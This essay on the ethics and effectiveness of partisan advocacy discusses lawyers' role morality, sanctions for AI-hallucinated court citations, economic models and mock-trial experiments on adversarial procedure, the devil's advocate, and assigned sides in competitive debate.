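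This is hard to settle with evidence, because a barrister who falsely claims a full diary leaves no more trace than one whose diary really is full. But the rule can be useful even if some barristers dodge it. A barrister who defends an unpopular client can truthfully say that they had to, so the public has less reason to treat them as the client's supporter. The 2023 pledge weakened that protection, because once some barristers publicly refuse fossil fuel work, people will read more into the decision of those who accept it.

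American lawyers can usually turn clients down. Under Model Rule 1.2(b), representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's political, economic, social or moral views. The rule describes the role fairly, but it can't stop people drawing conclusions from a lawyer's free choice of client. In 1993 the legal ethicist Monroe Freedman publicly asked the lawyer Michael Tigar to justify representing John Demjanjuk, who was accused of having been a Nazi death-camp guard. Freedman thought that lawyers who are free to choose their clients owe an explanation. Governments can draw conclusions too, as in 2025, when President Trump issued executive orders punishing several large law firms, partly over whom they had represented. Federal trial judges struck down four of the orders.

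### Does the role excuse the lawyer?

All these rules assume that lawyers may do things for clients that would be wrong for other people to do. Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and lawyer, questioned this assumption in a 1975 essay, soon after Watergate had disgraced several lawyers in the Nixon administration. He described lawyers as working in a simplified world where most moral questions are left to somebody else. For example, if a client wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War, the lawyer drafts the will without asking whether that is a good reason.

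Wasserstrom found this attitude easiest to defend in criminal cases, where the state threatens a person's liberty, and was much less comfortable with it elsewhere. He also doubted that lawyers can leave the role at work, since becoming a lawyer shapes how someone thinks and behaves generally. Unlike Johnson's tumbler, who goes back to walking on his feet, a lawyer who spends thirty years looking for the weak point in other people's statements may keep doing it outside work.

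The philosopher David Luban attacked the usual justification for harsh advocacy. A lawyer who has done something harsh says that the role required it, that the adversary system requires the role, and that the system produces justice. Luban accepts that this kind of reasoning can work, but the excuse is only as strong as the case for the system, which he thinks is weak outside criminal defence. Adversary procedure may be no worse than the alternatives, and replacing it would be disruptive, but Luban thinks these reasons are too weak to excuse serious harm to an innocent person. Experiments can partly answer whether opposing advocates help the judge or jury.

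Lawyers have often replied by pointing to a division of labour. As *The Spectator* described it in 1850, one advocate looks for all the evidence of truth on one side, another does the same on the opposite side, and the judge and jury put the two together. An advocate who started judging the case would do someone else's job badly and leave their own undone. This argument is persuasive when the opposing advocate does their half of the work, but that doesn't always happen.

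In a Minnesota case, *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a doctor hired by the defence examined a young man who had been hurt in a car crash and found an aneurysm in his aorta that could have killed him. The defence lawyers did not tell him. His own lawyer never asked for the doctor's report, and he settled for $6,500. About two years later, a routine medical check found the aneurysm, and he had surgery. In 1962 the state's supreme court upheld a decision to reopen the settlement, mainly because he had been a minor and a court had approved it without knowing about the aneurysm. It also said that no rule of ethics had required the defence lawyers to disclose it.

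Stephen Pepper, a law professor, gave a different reply in 1986, based on the client's autonomy. He argued that people need lawyers to use the law. If lawyers help only with lawful projects they approve of, they become an unelected group deciding what other people may do, and clients with unpopular views suffer most. Luban answered that Pepper confuses the value of letting people choose with the value of what they choose. It may be good that people decide for themselves whether to do something cruel, but that does not mean anyone has to help them do it.

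Pepper's argument is strong when the client would otherwise have no lawyer, but weak when the client is a company that could hire any of fifty firms. Neither reply would have justified silence about the aneurysm, because the division of labour had visibly failed and a person's life matters more than a defendant's freedom to settle cheaply.

### Signing what a machine wrote

Lawyers' use of language models is a new test of these duties. In 2023, lawyers in a New York case against the airline Avianca filed a ChatGPT-written document that cited nonexistent court decisions. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT for those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

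The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a homeless man was suing the council for temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him while it reviewed his case, when the statute said only that it "may". When the council's solicitor wrote that nobody could find the cases, the man's legal team dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

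The barrister denied using AI to write the document. The first judge said he could not tell whether she had, but did not need to know, because she had put her name to fake cases without caring whether they existed. He ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court later reasoned that she was in contempt of court either way, because either she had invented the cases deliberately or AI had produced them and her sworn denial was untrue. It chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and may have lacked proper supervision, but it referred her to her regulator.

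Her defence was that the legal principles were sound, so the false citations were like a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The court said this missed the point. A citation is part of a legal argument because the judge is supposed to give weight to what earlier courts decided, so an invented case is invented evidence even if the conclusion is correct.

In the second case, a man was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. He did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 referred to cases that did not exist, including a decision attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The client apologised and took the blame, but the court held the solicitor responsible because checking the law was the solicitor's job.

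The High Court treated AI output like the work of a trainee or the results of an internet search, which a lawyer may use but has to check. It did not think the risk would fall much if lawyers asked the AI tool to admit when it was unsure and to point out weaknesses in the case, as an earlier tribunal had suggested. It told lawyers to check the output against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who fail to do so may have to pay costs or face their regulator. If they deliberately deceive the court, it can refer them to the police, and perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

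A lawyer's signature is a safeguard because it identifies someone who had a duty to check the text and could lose their career over it, so the court does not have to find out how the text was written. In the United States, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure similarly makes whoever signs a filing certify, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a proper basis. Even Garfield Law, an English firm that uses AI to draft simple court documents, had to name human solicitors who remain accountable for those documents.

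Some courts also want to know when lawyers have used AI. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from a body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, gives examples:

- The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI.
- A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania requires lawyers to name the tool, mark the passages it generated, and certify that they have checked every citation.
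- New South Wales requires a statement in every affidavit and witness statement that AI did not generate its content. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions if they verify the citations.
- Singapore requires no disclosure in advance, but a court may ask a lawyer to confirm that they followed its guidance.

According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the Council's interim report of February 2026 proposed that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in written legal arguments or in documents setting out a claim or defence, provided that each document names the lawyer taking responsibility for it. The Council pointed out that AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to say when a lawyer has used it. A disclosure that appeared on nearly every document would give judges very little information.

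For evidence, however, the Council's final report, in October 2026, recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The recommendation is not yet in force, and the Council wants a new practice direction to put it into effect. In November, without waiting for that direction, a judge told expert witnesses to be open about using AI (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 2026).

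The Council's proposals follow the long-standing distinction between arguing and testifying. A judge can assess a legal argument without knowing who or what wrote it, as long as someone takes responsibility for its accuracy. A witness statement is valuable because it comes from a person who was there, and a fluent AI draft may add details the witness never noticed or obscure doubts that a cross-examiner would want to explore.

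Checking citations catches invented cases, but it does little about selective evidence. A lawyer can verify every citation in an AI-written brief, disclose the adverse law, and still sign a one-sided account of the facts, as they could with a brief drafted by a junior colleague. The court relies on the other side's lawyer to counter it.

The signature also protects the court less when people represent themselves, because no professional regulator can discipline them. They increasingly use chatbots to prepare their cases, and for some a chatbot is the only legal advice they can get. They must not knowingly mislead the court, but few know how to check a citation. The Council left them out of its review. It said requiring them to declare AI use might at least warn the judge, though they might ignore the requirement, and that it did not want to discourage people from using a tool that could help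 them get a hearing.

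## Does paid opposition help the person who decides? Models and experiments

English and American courts count on the opposing lawyer to supply what a one-sided case leaves out. Many lawyers believe that two opponents uncover more of the truth than a neutral investigator would. Economists have examined that belief with mathematical models, and psychologists and legal scholars with mock trials. Paid opposition helps in some of these models and trials, though often for reasons that lawyers don't usually give.

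### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

The best-known economic argument for paid partisans comes from Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), which Beniers, Dur and Swank restate and extend in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003). In the model, a decider can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. For example, a minister might be considering whether to raise or lower a speed limit. There may be a good reason to raise it, a good reason to lower it, both or neither. If the minister sees evidence for only one change, the minister should make that change. If the minister sees evidence for both or for neither, the limit should stay as it is.

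The minister needs someone to look for the evidence. Searching on one side takes an amount K of time and effort and finds something with probability x. The minister can't observe how hard anyone looked, and a contract can't reward good evidence because an outsider couldn't verify its quality. The pay therefore has to depend on the minister's decision, which anyone can see.

Suppose that x is 0.3 and K is 1, and that a single investigator earns a reward of 5 if the limit changes in either direction. (A reward for leaving the limit alone would go to an investigator who did nothing.)

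| Sides searched | Chance that the limit changes | Expected reward | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 30% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 42% | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 |

If the investigator searches both sides, the limit changes only if exactly one search succeeds. In the 9% of cases where both succeed, the findings cancel out and the investigator earns no more than if both had failed. The second search takes as much effort as the first but adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of a reward, so the investigator stops after one side.

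To get both sides searched, the minister must offer a reward w that makes two searches pay at least as well as one:

2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K

So w must be at least K/(x(1 − 2x)), or about 8.3. The investigator has a 42% chance of earning w, so the expected pay is 3.5.

Suppose the minister hires two advocates instead. One earns a reward only if the limit goes up, and the other only if it goes down. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has probability x(1 − x), or 21%. A reward of K/(x(1 − x)), about 4.8, just covers the cost of searching. Each advocate's expected pay is 1, so the minister gets the same evidence for 2 instead of 3.5.

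The saving depends on how easy evidence is to find. If x is 0.05, the neutral investigator costs about 2.1 and the advocates still cost 2. If x is 0.45, the investigator costs 11. If x is 0.5 or more, no reward will get the investigator to search both sides, because searching the second side no longer makes a change more likely.

People do seem to respond to conflicting tasks in this way. *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which effort on one task made success at the other less likely. Participants put effort into both tasks significantly less often when one person was responsible for both than when two people had one each.

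But the argument doesn't apply to an investigator on a fixed salary who wants to get the answer right. Nor does it hold if the minister can pay for evidence directly. A bonus of K/x (about 3.3) for each piece of evidence would get both sides searched at an expected cost of 2. The argument applies best to people whose careers depend on their reports having some effect, such as consultants who hope for more work.

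### When one side finds something first

The advocates cost this little partly because the model gives them only one chance to search. Beniers and colleagues use two periods, so an advocate whose first search fails can search again. Suppose that good evidence exists on each side 60% of the time and that a search finds existing evidence half the time. A first search still succeeds 30% of the time, but a repeat search after a failure succeeds only about 21% of the time, because the failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find.

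If the advocate for a higher limit finds evidence in the first period, the advocate for a lower limit can at best restore the status quo, and will keep looking only if the minister rewards that outcome too. But then advocates can earn money even when nobody has found anything. On these figures, each advocate earns about 3 units more than the searching costs them.

As a remedy, Beniers and colleagues suggest letting the advocates search in turn. The minister can then make the second advocate's reward depend on what the first one found, and neither earns more than the search costs. They think this may explain why many governments let spending ministries argue for their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. But the decision then takes longer, or each side gets less time.

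Hiring several neutral investigators may not solve the problem either. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, explains that each is tempted to leave the work to the others, more so as the group grows. The exception is when findings are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose two findings are worth 10 together but only 3 each on their own, and each costs 6 to obtain. One person responsible for both would do nothing, because the total cost is 12. If two people are responsible for one finding each, and each trusts the other to search, both have a reason to search because their own finding adds 7 and costs 6.

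A decider can also get more evidence by requiring stronger proof. Stephenson gives the example of a prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty. She will investigate more thoroughly if she has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt than if she only has to show that it is more likely than not. But if the standard is too high, she may decide the case is hopeless and not investigate at all. The burden of proof therefore affects how much evidence reaches the court, as well as who wins when the evidence is weak.

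### What remains when searching is almost free

The saving from using advocates shrinks as K, the cost of a search, falls. If a search costs 0.001 instead of 1, the neutral investigator costs 0.0035 and the two advocates cost 0.002, a negligible difference. A language model can look for arguments on either side of a moral question at almost no cost, so the saving is little reason to prefer opposed advocates when a model does the searching.

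The temptation to hide evidence doesn't shrink as searching gets easier. The basic model rules out concealment, but an investigator who is rewarded only for a change has an obvious motive to hide one of two conflicting findings. With x at 0.3, an investigator who searched both sides and hid the inconvenient finding would earn the reward 51% of the time instead of 42%. In these extra 9% of cases, the minister would act on half the evidence. An opponent who has found the hidden half will reveal it.

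In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed parties who already have information and can conceal but not forge it. As Beniers and colleagues summarise the argument, a sophisticated decider understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. An unsophisticated decider learns only what somebody shows them, and so benefits from hearing rivals who want different outcomes. Enke's participants, who averaged the numbers on the screen and forgot the missing ones, were unsophisticated in this sense, and many readers probably are too.

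Competition between advocates brings out a fact only if one of them knows it and gains from revealing it. Two advocates arguing over whether to raise or lower a speed limit may keep quiet about evidence that a roundabout would save more lives. In moral debates, opponents often share an assumption that neither wants to question.

The model is also a poor guide to moral questions because its decider leaves things alone whenever there is evidence on both sides. Nearly every serious moral question has good considerations on both sides, so someone who followed this rule would almost never act. Deciding such questions requires weighing those considerations, which the model doesn't help with.

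Other models lead to different conclusions about whether opposed parties help. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two interested parties. The second arbitrator does better, even if the first is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof well. For example, a factory usually knows more about its own emissions than its neighbours do, so if neither side produces figures, the arbitrator can count that against the factory.

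Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure is always better. In their model, a decider who hears opposed parties compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. Suppose nine findings slightly favour a reform, scoring +1 each, and one counts heavily against it, scoring −4. Adding the strongest finding from each side gives −3, while the average of all ten is +0.5. The parties know more about the dispute than the investigator does, but whether that advantage outweighs the distortion depends on the case.

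### Questioning the other side's witness

Opposing lawyers also attack each other's evidence. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, note that he also thought a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false, and they show how cross-examination can leave a court worse off.

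In a simple version of their model, a plaintiff shows the court a favourable document and may be hiding another that would decide the case for the defendant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 80 of 100 such cases the plaintiff has nothing to hide and deserves to win, and in the other 20 the plaintiff is hiding the decisive document. Without cross-examination, the court finds for the plaintiff every time and makes 20 mistakes.

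Now suppose the defendant's lawyer cross-examines, choosing questions that make plaintiffs look evasive whether they are or not, and that 15 of the dishonest plaintiffs and 15 of the honest ones do badly. A plaintiff who does badly is then as likely to be honest as dishonest, so the court finds for the defendant, because the plaintiff carries the burden of proof. The court wrongly rejects 15 honest plaintiffs and still believes 5 dishonest ones, so it again makes 20 mistakes. A skilled cross-examiner will always press until the court is only just willing to find against the plaintiffs who do badly, and the questioning then causes as many mistakes as it prevents.

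The overall result is worse than no change, because both sides have less reason to gather evidence and the court decides with less information. Plaintiffs expect this treatment to make them less likely to win with their evidence, and defendants can rely on discrediting the plaintiff instead.

Redirect examination helps to repair the damage by letting the plaintiff's own lawyer ask follow-up questions, including the one the cross-examiner deliberately avoided. If this saves the cases of 10 honest plaintiffs and 3 dishonest ones, the court's mistakes fall from 20 to 13. Questions from the judge can do the same. Plaintiffs still have less reason to gather evidence than they would without cross-examination, so the net benefit depends on which effect is larger. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a procedure which allows cross-examination should also allow a reply to it.

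### Law students buying facts

The most direct test of whether partisans investigate harder is *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a criminal case. Two friends who gambled together, Adams and Zemp, had quarrelled in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only question was whether Adams had used more force than he needed to defend himself.

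Each student had five opportunities to buy facts about the case with points, which they believed affected their earnings. Each further fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The experimenters told half the students to help one of the parties, and said their earnings would depend partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student also learned which of these roles the opposing lawyer had. The experimenters controlled the facts on offer, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of what a student found favoured that student's side.

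Partisans searched harder than the neutral students only when 25% of the facts favoured their client. In that situation they bought 24.5 facts on average against a neutral opponent and 27.5 against another partisan, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for neutral students. When half or three-quarters of the facts were favourable, partisans bought about as many as the neutral students did.

Partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of facts as they had found) to 1 (the greatest possible slant), they averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, while neutral students stayed below 0.15.

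The experimenters also worked out what a judge would have received from each pair of lawyers. The first figure in each cell of this table is the share of facts that favour one party, which in the mixed pairs is the party with the partisan lawyer.

| Facts the pair found | Sent by two neutral lawyers | Sent by one partisan and one neutral lawyer | Sent by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
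| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

When a partisan faced a nonpartisan and started with 75% of the facts in their favor, the facts that reached the judge favored the partisan 88–12. A partisan without a partisan opponent always gained. Two partisans cancelled each other out when the evidence was balanced, but they made lopsided evidence look closer than it was.

The lopsided result comes almost entirely from extra searching by the weaker side. A partisan for whom 25% of the facts were favourable bought 27.5 facts and found about seven favourable ones. The opponent, for whom 75% were favourable, stopped at 17 and found about thirteen. If each passed on only the favourable facts, the weaker side would supply about 35% of what the judge saw, close to the 36% that Lind and colleagues report.

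The losing side's extra search helps the judge if the first facts found were misleading, because it corrects some of the error. If those facts gave an accurate picture, the search makes the contest look closer than it is. Lind and colleagues thought this bias towards the underdog would suit a legal system that requires overwhelming proof before it acts. They did not find that partisans gave the judge more information overall. Every kind of pair supplied between 18 and about 20 different facts.

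The experiment also shows that investigators can be diligent without a stake in the verdict. The neutral students' pay did not depend on which side won, and they gave up points for every fact they bought, yet they bought around twenty. This doesn't refute Dewatripont and Tirole's argument, which concerns investigators whose pay does depend on the decision. But it suggests that a fixed fee and an instruction to be fair may sometimes be enough to make investigators diligent.

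### What the mock trials left out

Thibaut and Walker collected these and other studies in *Procedural Justice* (1975) and concluded that the adversary system was better. Diamond and Zeisel praised their ingenuity in a 1977 review but doubted the conclusion.

The reviewers object that each student had a single case, while a busy public defender has dozens. When a case looks weak, that lawyer may negotiate a plea and spend the time on clients who have a better chance. The extra searching that Lind and colleagues found could then disappear, or lawyers could even search less when a case looks weak. The reviewers suggest testing this by giving each participant several cases at once.

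Diamond and Zeisel also thought that the experiments compared the adversary system with a parody of the European one. In European criminal courts, prosecution and defence lawyers oppose each other, and both suggest evidence. The judge asks most of the questions, but the lawyers can add their own. An active American judge may run a trial in much the same way. The students who played neutral lawyers had no real equivalent in either system, so the experiments offer little help in deciding whether France should copy the United States.

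Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* compares how continental and adversary courts hear evidence. In a continental court, the witness first tells the story in their own words, and then the judge asks questions, having read a file on the case beforehand to know what to ask. In an adversary trial, each side calls its own witnesses, often after rehearsing the testimony with them, and the decider hears two alternating one-sided accounts. Damaska thinks researchers can hardly measure which system is more accurate in real cases, because they would need an independent way to know what happened. That is why they use mock trials, even though these are artificial.

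Another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments examined the decider's bias. As Diamond and Zeisel describe it, half the participants first read a series of cases in which similar conduct had usually turned out to be unlawful. Everyone then heard fifty short statements about a new case, half for each side. Reading the earlier cases made participants more likely to convict, but the effect was smaller when two opposed lawyers presented the statements than when one neutral person did. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what partisans tell them and are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. Under both arrangements, the side heard last had more influence.

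This is probably the best evidence in the book for opposed advocates, because the participants heard the same kind of balanced evidence either way. It also suggests that readers who trust a single balanced summary of a moral question may check less carefully whether it supports what they already thought.

### When opponents know each other's secrets

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) found that inquisitorial procedure was better at bringing out the decisive fact when only one party had information about it. When the parties' information was correlated, so that each knew something about what the other knew, adversarial procedure did better.

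A likely explanation is that an opponent with a hint knows which questions to ask. A wife disputing her husband's account of his finances may remember the name of a bank. A stranger suing the same man has no such hint, and a neutral judge who can question him directly may learn more than the stranger would. By this reasoning, guaranteeing that there is an opponent works best when the opponent knows the subject well.

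Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at what deciders did when the decisive facts never came out. The deciders did not draw conclusions from silence the way Shin's arbitrator does. Those who had heard opposed parties were more inclined to divide the money equally. An equal split treats two opposing claims as equally strong just because both exist, even though it can look fair. A listener who left Carneades' two speeches half convinced of each would be making the same mistake.

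Besides accuracy, opposition affects legal spending, settlements and appeals. In an experiment by Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022), people spent less on litigation under an inquisitorial system, but they also settled fewer cases. The minister in Dewatripont and Tirole's model controls what the advocates earn, whereas litigants pay for their own lawyers and may spend heavily to outdo each other. In favor of opposition, Iossa and Palumbo argue in *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker* that parties who supply the evidence are better placed to use appeals against a decider who abuses power, because a losing party who gathered the evidence knows what the judge ignored.

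People also care about how a procedure feels. In Thibaut and Walker's studies, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred adversary procedure, although France and Germany mainly use inquisitorial procedure. But Sevier (2014) found in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* that litigants' opinions of adversary procedure, including how much truth they thought it produced, depended heavily on the outcome, while their opinions of inquisitorial procedure did not. The popularity of adversary procedure is therefore weak evidence that it finds the truth.

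### How the role affects the advocate's own judgment

The advocates described so far knew which evidence helped them and chose what to show. Real advocates often misjudge their own case. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver.

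In a later version, some students learned their role only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. So the role seems to affect people largely through how they read. A student who is already on the motorcyclist's side notices the driver's speed and passes quickly over the missing headlamp. Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case also brought the two sides' guesses closer together.

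Practising lawyers misjudge their cases too. The psychologist Jane Goodman-Delahunty and her colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum result they would consider a success in a case they were handling, and 44% ended up with less. The study had no comparison group of neutral lawyers reading the same files, so some of this may be ordinary overconfidence rather than an effect of taking sides.

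Better evidence that taking a side affects judgment comes from expert witnesses, who are supposed to be neutral. In a 2013 study, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues paid about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from identical files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores.

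The law students who bought facts may have made a similar error. Partisans facing another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client. Those who passed on more of these facts also tended to overestimate how much of the evidence was on their side. Lind and colleagues suggest that they had mistaken unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel's alternative explanation is that a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact does better to mention it first. Defence lawyers often do this with a client's criminal record.

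Misjudgment of this kind is a form of self-persuasion, which also affects student debaters. It makes an advocate's sincerity a poor guide for the decider, because an advocate who has spent months reading the evidence from one side can honestly believe that side's account. It can also harm the client, if the lawyer turns down a good settlement. A client who wants a reliable opinion of their chances should probably ask a lawyer who doesn't know which side they are on.

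### Appointing someone to disagree

Some decisions have no natural opponent. When the Catholic Church considered declaring someone a saint, the candidate's admirers collected the evidence, and usually nobody had a strong interest in disputing it. In 1587 Pope Sixtus V formally established the office of Promoter of the Faith. The Promoter, known as the devil's advocate, had to raise objections to the evidence of the candidate's virtues and miracles. Like the citizens Athens elected to defend a law, he argued because he had been appointed to, and everyone involved knew this.

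In 1983 John Paul II greatly reduced the role of the Promoter of the Faith, who still exists but no longer acts as a prosecutor. An official called a relator now supervises a detailed historical study of the candidate's life, which is closer to an inquisitorial procedure. John Paul II went on to canonise nearly five hundred people, compared with about a hundred under all earlier twentieth-century popes combined.

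Other factors could also explain why canonisations rose after John Paul II reduced the devil's advocate's role. He required fewer miracles, wanted saints from more parts of the world, and canonised some large groups together, including 103 Korean martyrs in 1984. The rise also doesn't show that the Church made more mistakes, since nobody outside it can check whether someone is in heaven.

Companies and governments have copied the idea by asking someone in a meeting to argue against the plan. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published experiments that compared this role-played dissent with sincere dissent. In one experiment, groups faced either a member who sincerely disagreed or a member told to play devil's advocate. The researchers tried three versions of the devil's advocate: the group did not know the person's real view, knew that the person disagreed with the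 assigned position, or knew that the person agreed with it. Sincere dissent led to more and better thinking than any of the three.

The third version is the surprising one because that devil's advocate believed what they were arguing and the group knew it. The assignment itself seems to have weakened the effect. Perhaps people feel less need to reconsider when they can attribute an objection to the role, or they respect someone who disagrees without being asked to. In another of the 2001 experiments, a devil's advocate led people to think of more support for the view they already held. A manager who appoints a devil's advocate and then approves the plan anyway may therefore become more confident in it without having any better reason to be.

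These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer, and sincere dissenters can be wrong. They also don't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic. In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. When everyone in a group agrees, an appointed critic may be the best critic available.

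If somebody does disagree, it makes sense to invite them instead. When the Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood in the early 2000s, it took evidence from Christopher Hitchens, an atheist journalist who had written a hostile book about her. He joked that he was representing the devil without charging a fee. The Church declared her a saint in 2016.

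## Competitive debate: sides assigned by lot

At a debating tournament, the organisers assign both sides, and everyone knows that neither team chose its position. A devil's advocate, by contrast, argues an assigned side against people who believe in theirs. American college debaters were competing with assigned sides by the early twentieth century, and people have argued for almost as long about whether the practice is honest.

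### Two formats

The National Debate Tournament is a championship for American college debaters, who spend an academic year on one topic, called the resolution. Each two-person team argues for the resolution (the affirmative side) in half of its preliminary rounds and against it (the negative side) in the other half. In the knockout rounds, teams that have met before swap sides. Teams that haven't met toss a coin, unless they want opposite sides.

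Under the rules of the National Debate Tournament (2026), each debater gives one speech of up to nine minutes and a rebuttal of up to six. After the longer speech, an opponent cross-examines the debater for three minutes. The affirmative speaks first and last. The negative gives two speeches in a row in the middle, for up to fifteen minutes in total, and the affirmative then has six minutes to answer them. Once a team has used its ten minutes of preparation time, any further delay comes out of its next speeches, so the clock works much as it did in Athens.

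British Parliamentary debating, the format of the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), gives speakers far less warning. The organisers announce a new motion before each round and assign sides at random, and debaters then have fifteen minutes to prepare. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), which the chief judges of the 2026 championship have since updated, two teams of two speakers support the motion and two oppose it, but the judges rank all four teams. The second team on each side therefore has to find something its allies missed. The last opposition speaker may not introduce new arguments, because nobody could answer them.

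| | National Debate Tournament | British Parliamentary |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | One resolution for the year | A new motion each round |
| Sides | Alternating, then by swap or coin toss | Random |
| Research | Months | None after the motion is announced |
| Speaking time per side | 30 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Questions | Timed cross-examination | Short interruptions, which the speaker may refuse |
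| Result | One winner | Four teams in order |

### Judges and evidence

Judges at the National Debate Tournament declare conflicts of interest, such as having coached one of the debaters or competed for the same college in the past four years. Teams also rank the judges, and the organisers use both teams' rankings to choose a panel. The debaters therefore have some say in who decides, as parties to an arbitration often do.

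The judges are supposed to ignore their own opinions of the topic. The Reagan Foundation's *2027 Official Judge's Handbook*, written for an American debating contest, asks judges to assess argument and communication, not whether they agree. A British Parliamentary guide from Oxford Schools includes the standard of the "ordinary intelligent voter", an imaginary person who follows the news and is open to persuasion but has no specialist knowledge. So an economist judging a debate about tariffs should not mark a team down for an error that only an economist would notice. This is fair to the debaters, but it means a false claim can help a team win if the opponents don't challenge it.

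American debate rules do penalize fabrication. Debaters read out quotations from published sources, and they must give enough detail for others to find the original and make clear which words they read and which they skipped. If a judge decides that a team has falsified or distorted evidence, the team loses the round and the speaker responsible gets zero points. If at least two judges on the panel agree, the case goes to an appeals committee, which can bar the team from the knockout rounds. Advocates in court rarely face a penalty this quickly. The rule does not cover selective use of evidence, which the other team has to expose.

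Debating bodies are still working out what to do about AI. The National Debate Tournament bans help from "anyone" outside the team once a round has begun. Its drafters probably had human coaches in mind, and it is unclear whether the ban covers language models. The National Speech & Debate Association, which runs a national tournament for American high schools, wrote an explicit rule for 2026. In debate events, students may use generative AI to find articles and ideas, but they should not cite it as a source, and they must be able to produce the original of anything they quote. In events where students write their own speeches, they may not quote or paraphrase AI text unless the speech is about AI. The Ohio Speech and Debate Association's ethical standards forbid students from passing off AI text as their own work.

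The rule for debate events resembles the English proposals on court documents, which are also stricter about evidence than about argument.

### The year of the China topic

In 1954 American college debating societies voted to spend the next year debating whether the United States should recognise the Communist government of China. Chinese and American troops had fought each other in Korea until the previous summer, and Senator Joseph McCarthy was still accusing public officials of Communist sympathies. According to *1954 original ballot* (2006), a blog post that reproduces the vote totals, the runner-up was farm price supports.

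Four state teachers colleges in Nebraska banned the topic. Herbert Cushing, who ran the one at Kearney, objected to students spending half their time on the Communist side. *COMMIES TAKE OVER DEBATE!!* (2006) reprints New York Times reports in which he also suspected somebody of trying to indoctrinate American students "with dangerous philosophy".

West Point and Annapolis would not let their students debate it either. According to *‘See It Now’ May Picture Winstead* (1954), a report in Wake Forest College's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, the Army did not want cadets debating a controversial subject on which the country already had a policy. The Navy thought that a midshipman who argued the affirmative would in effect be upholding the Communist party line, and that he would expose himself to misrepresentation and give the Communists propaganda.

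West Point offered to debate farm subsidies instead. The New York Times pointed out that these were also controversial, and that the country had already had a policy on them for more than twenty years. It added that Britain recognised Communist China, and asked whether the Navy thought Winston Churchill's government was following the party line.

Roanoke College in Virginia reportedly refused to argue the affirmative because it considered doing so dangerous for students. When a Duke debater had asked Edward Robeson, a Virginia congressman, for material, Robeson replied by asking which faculty member was responsible for the team. He said he hoped the student would not argue for recognition, since quotations from the speeches "may embarrass you for the rest of your life".

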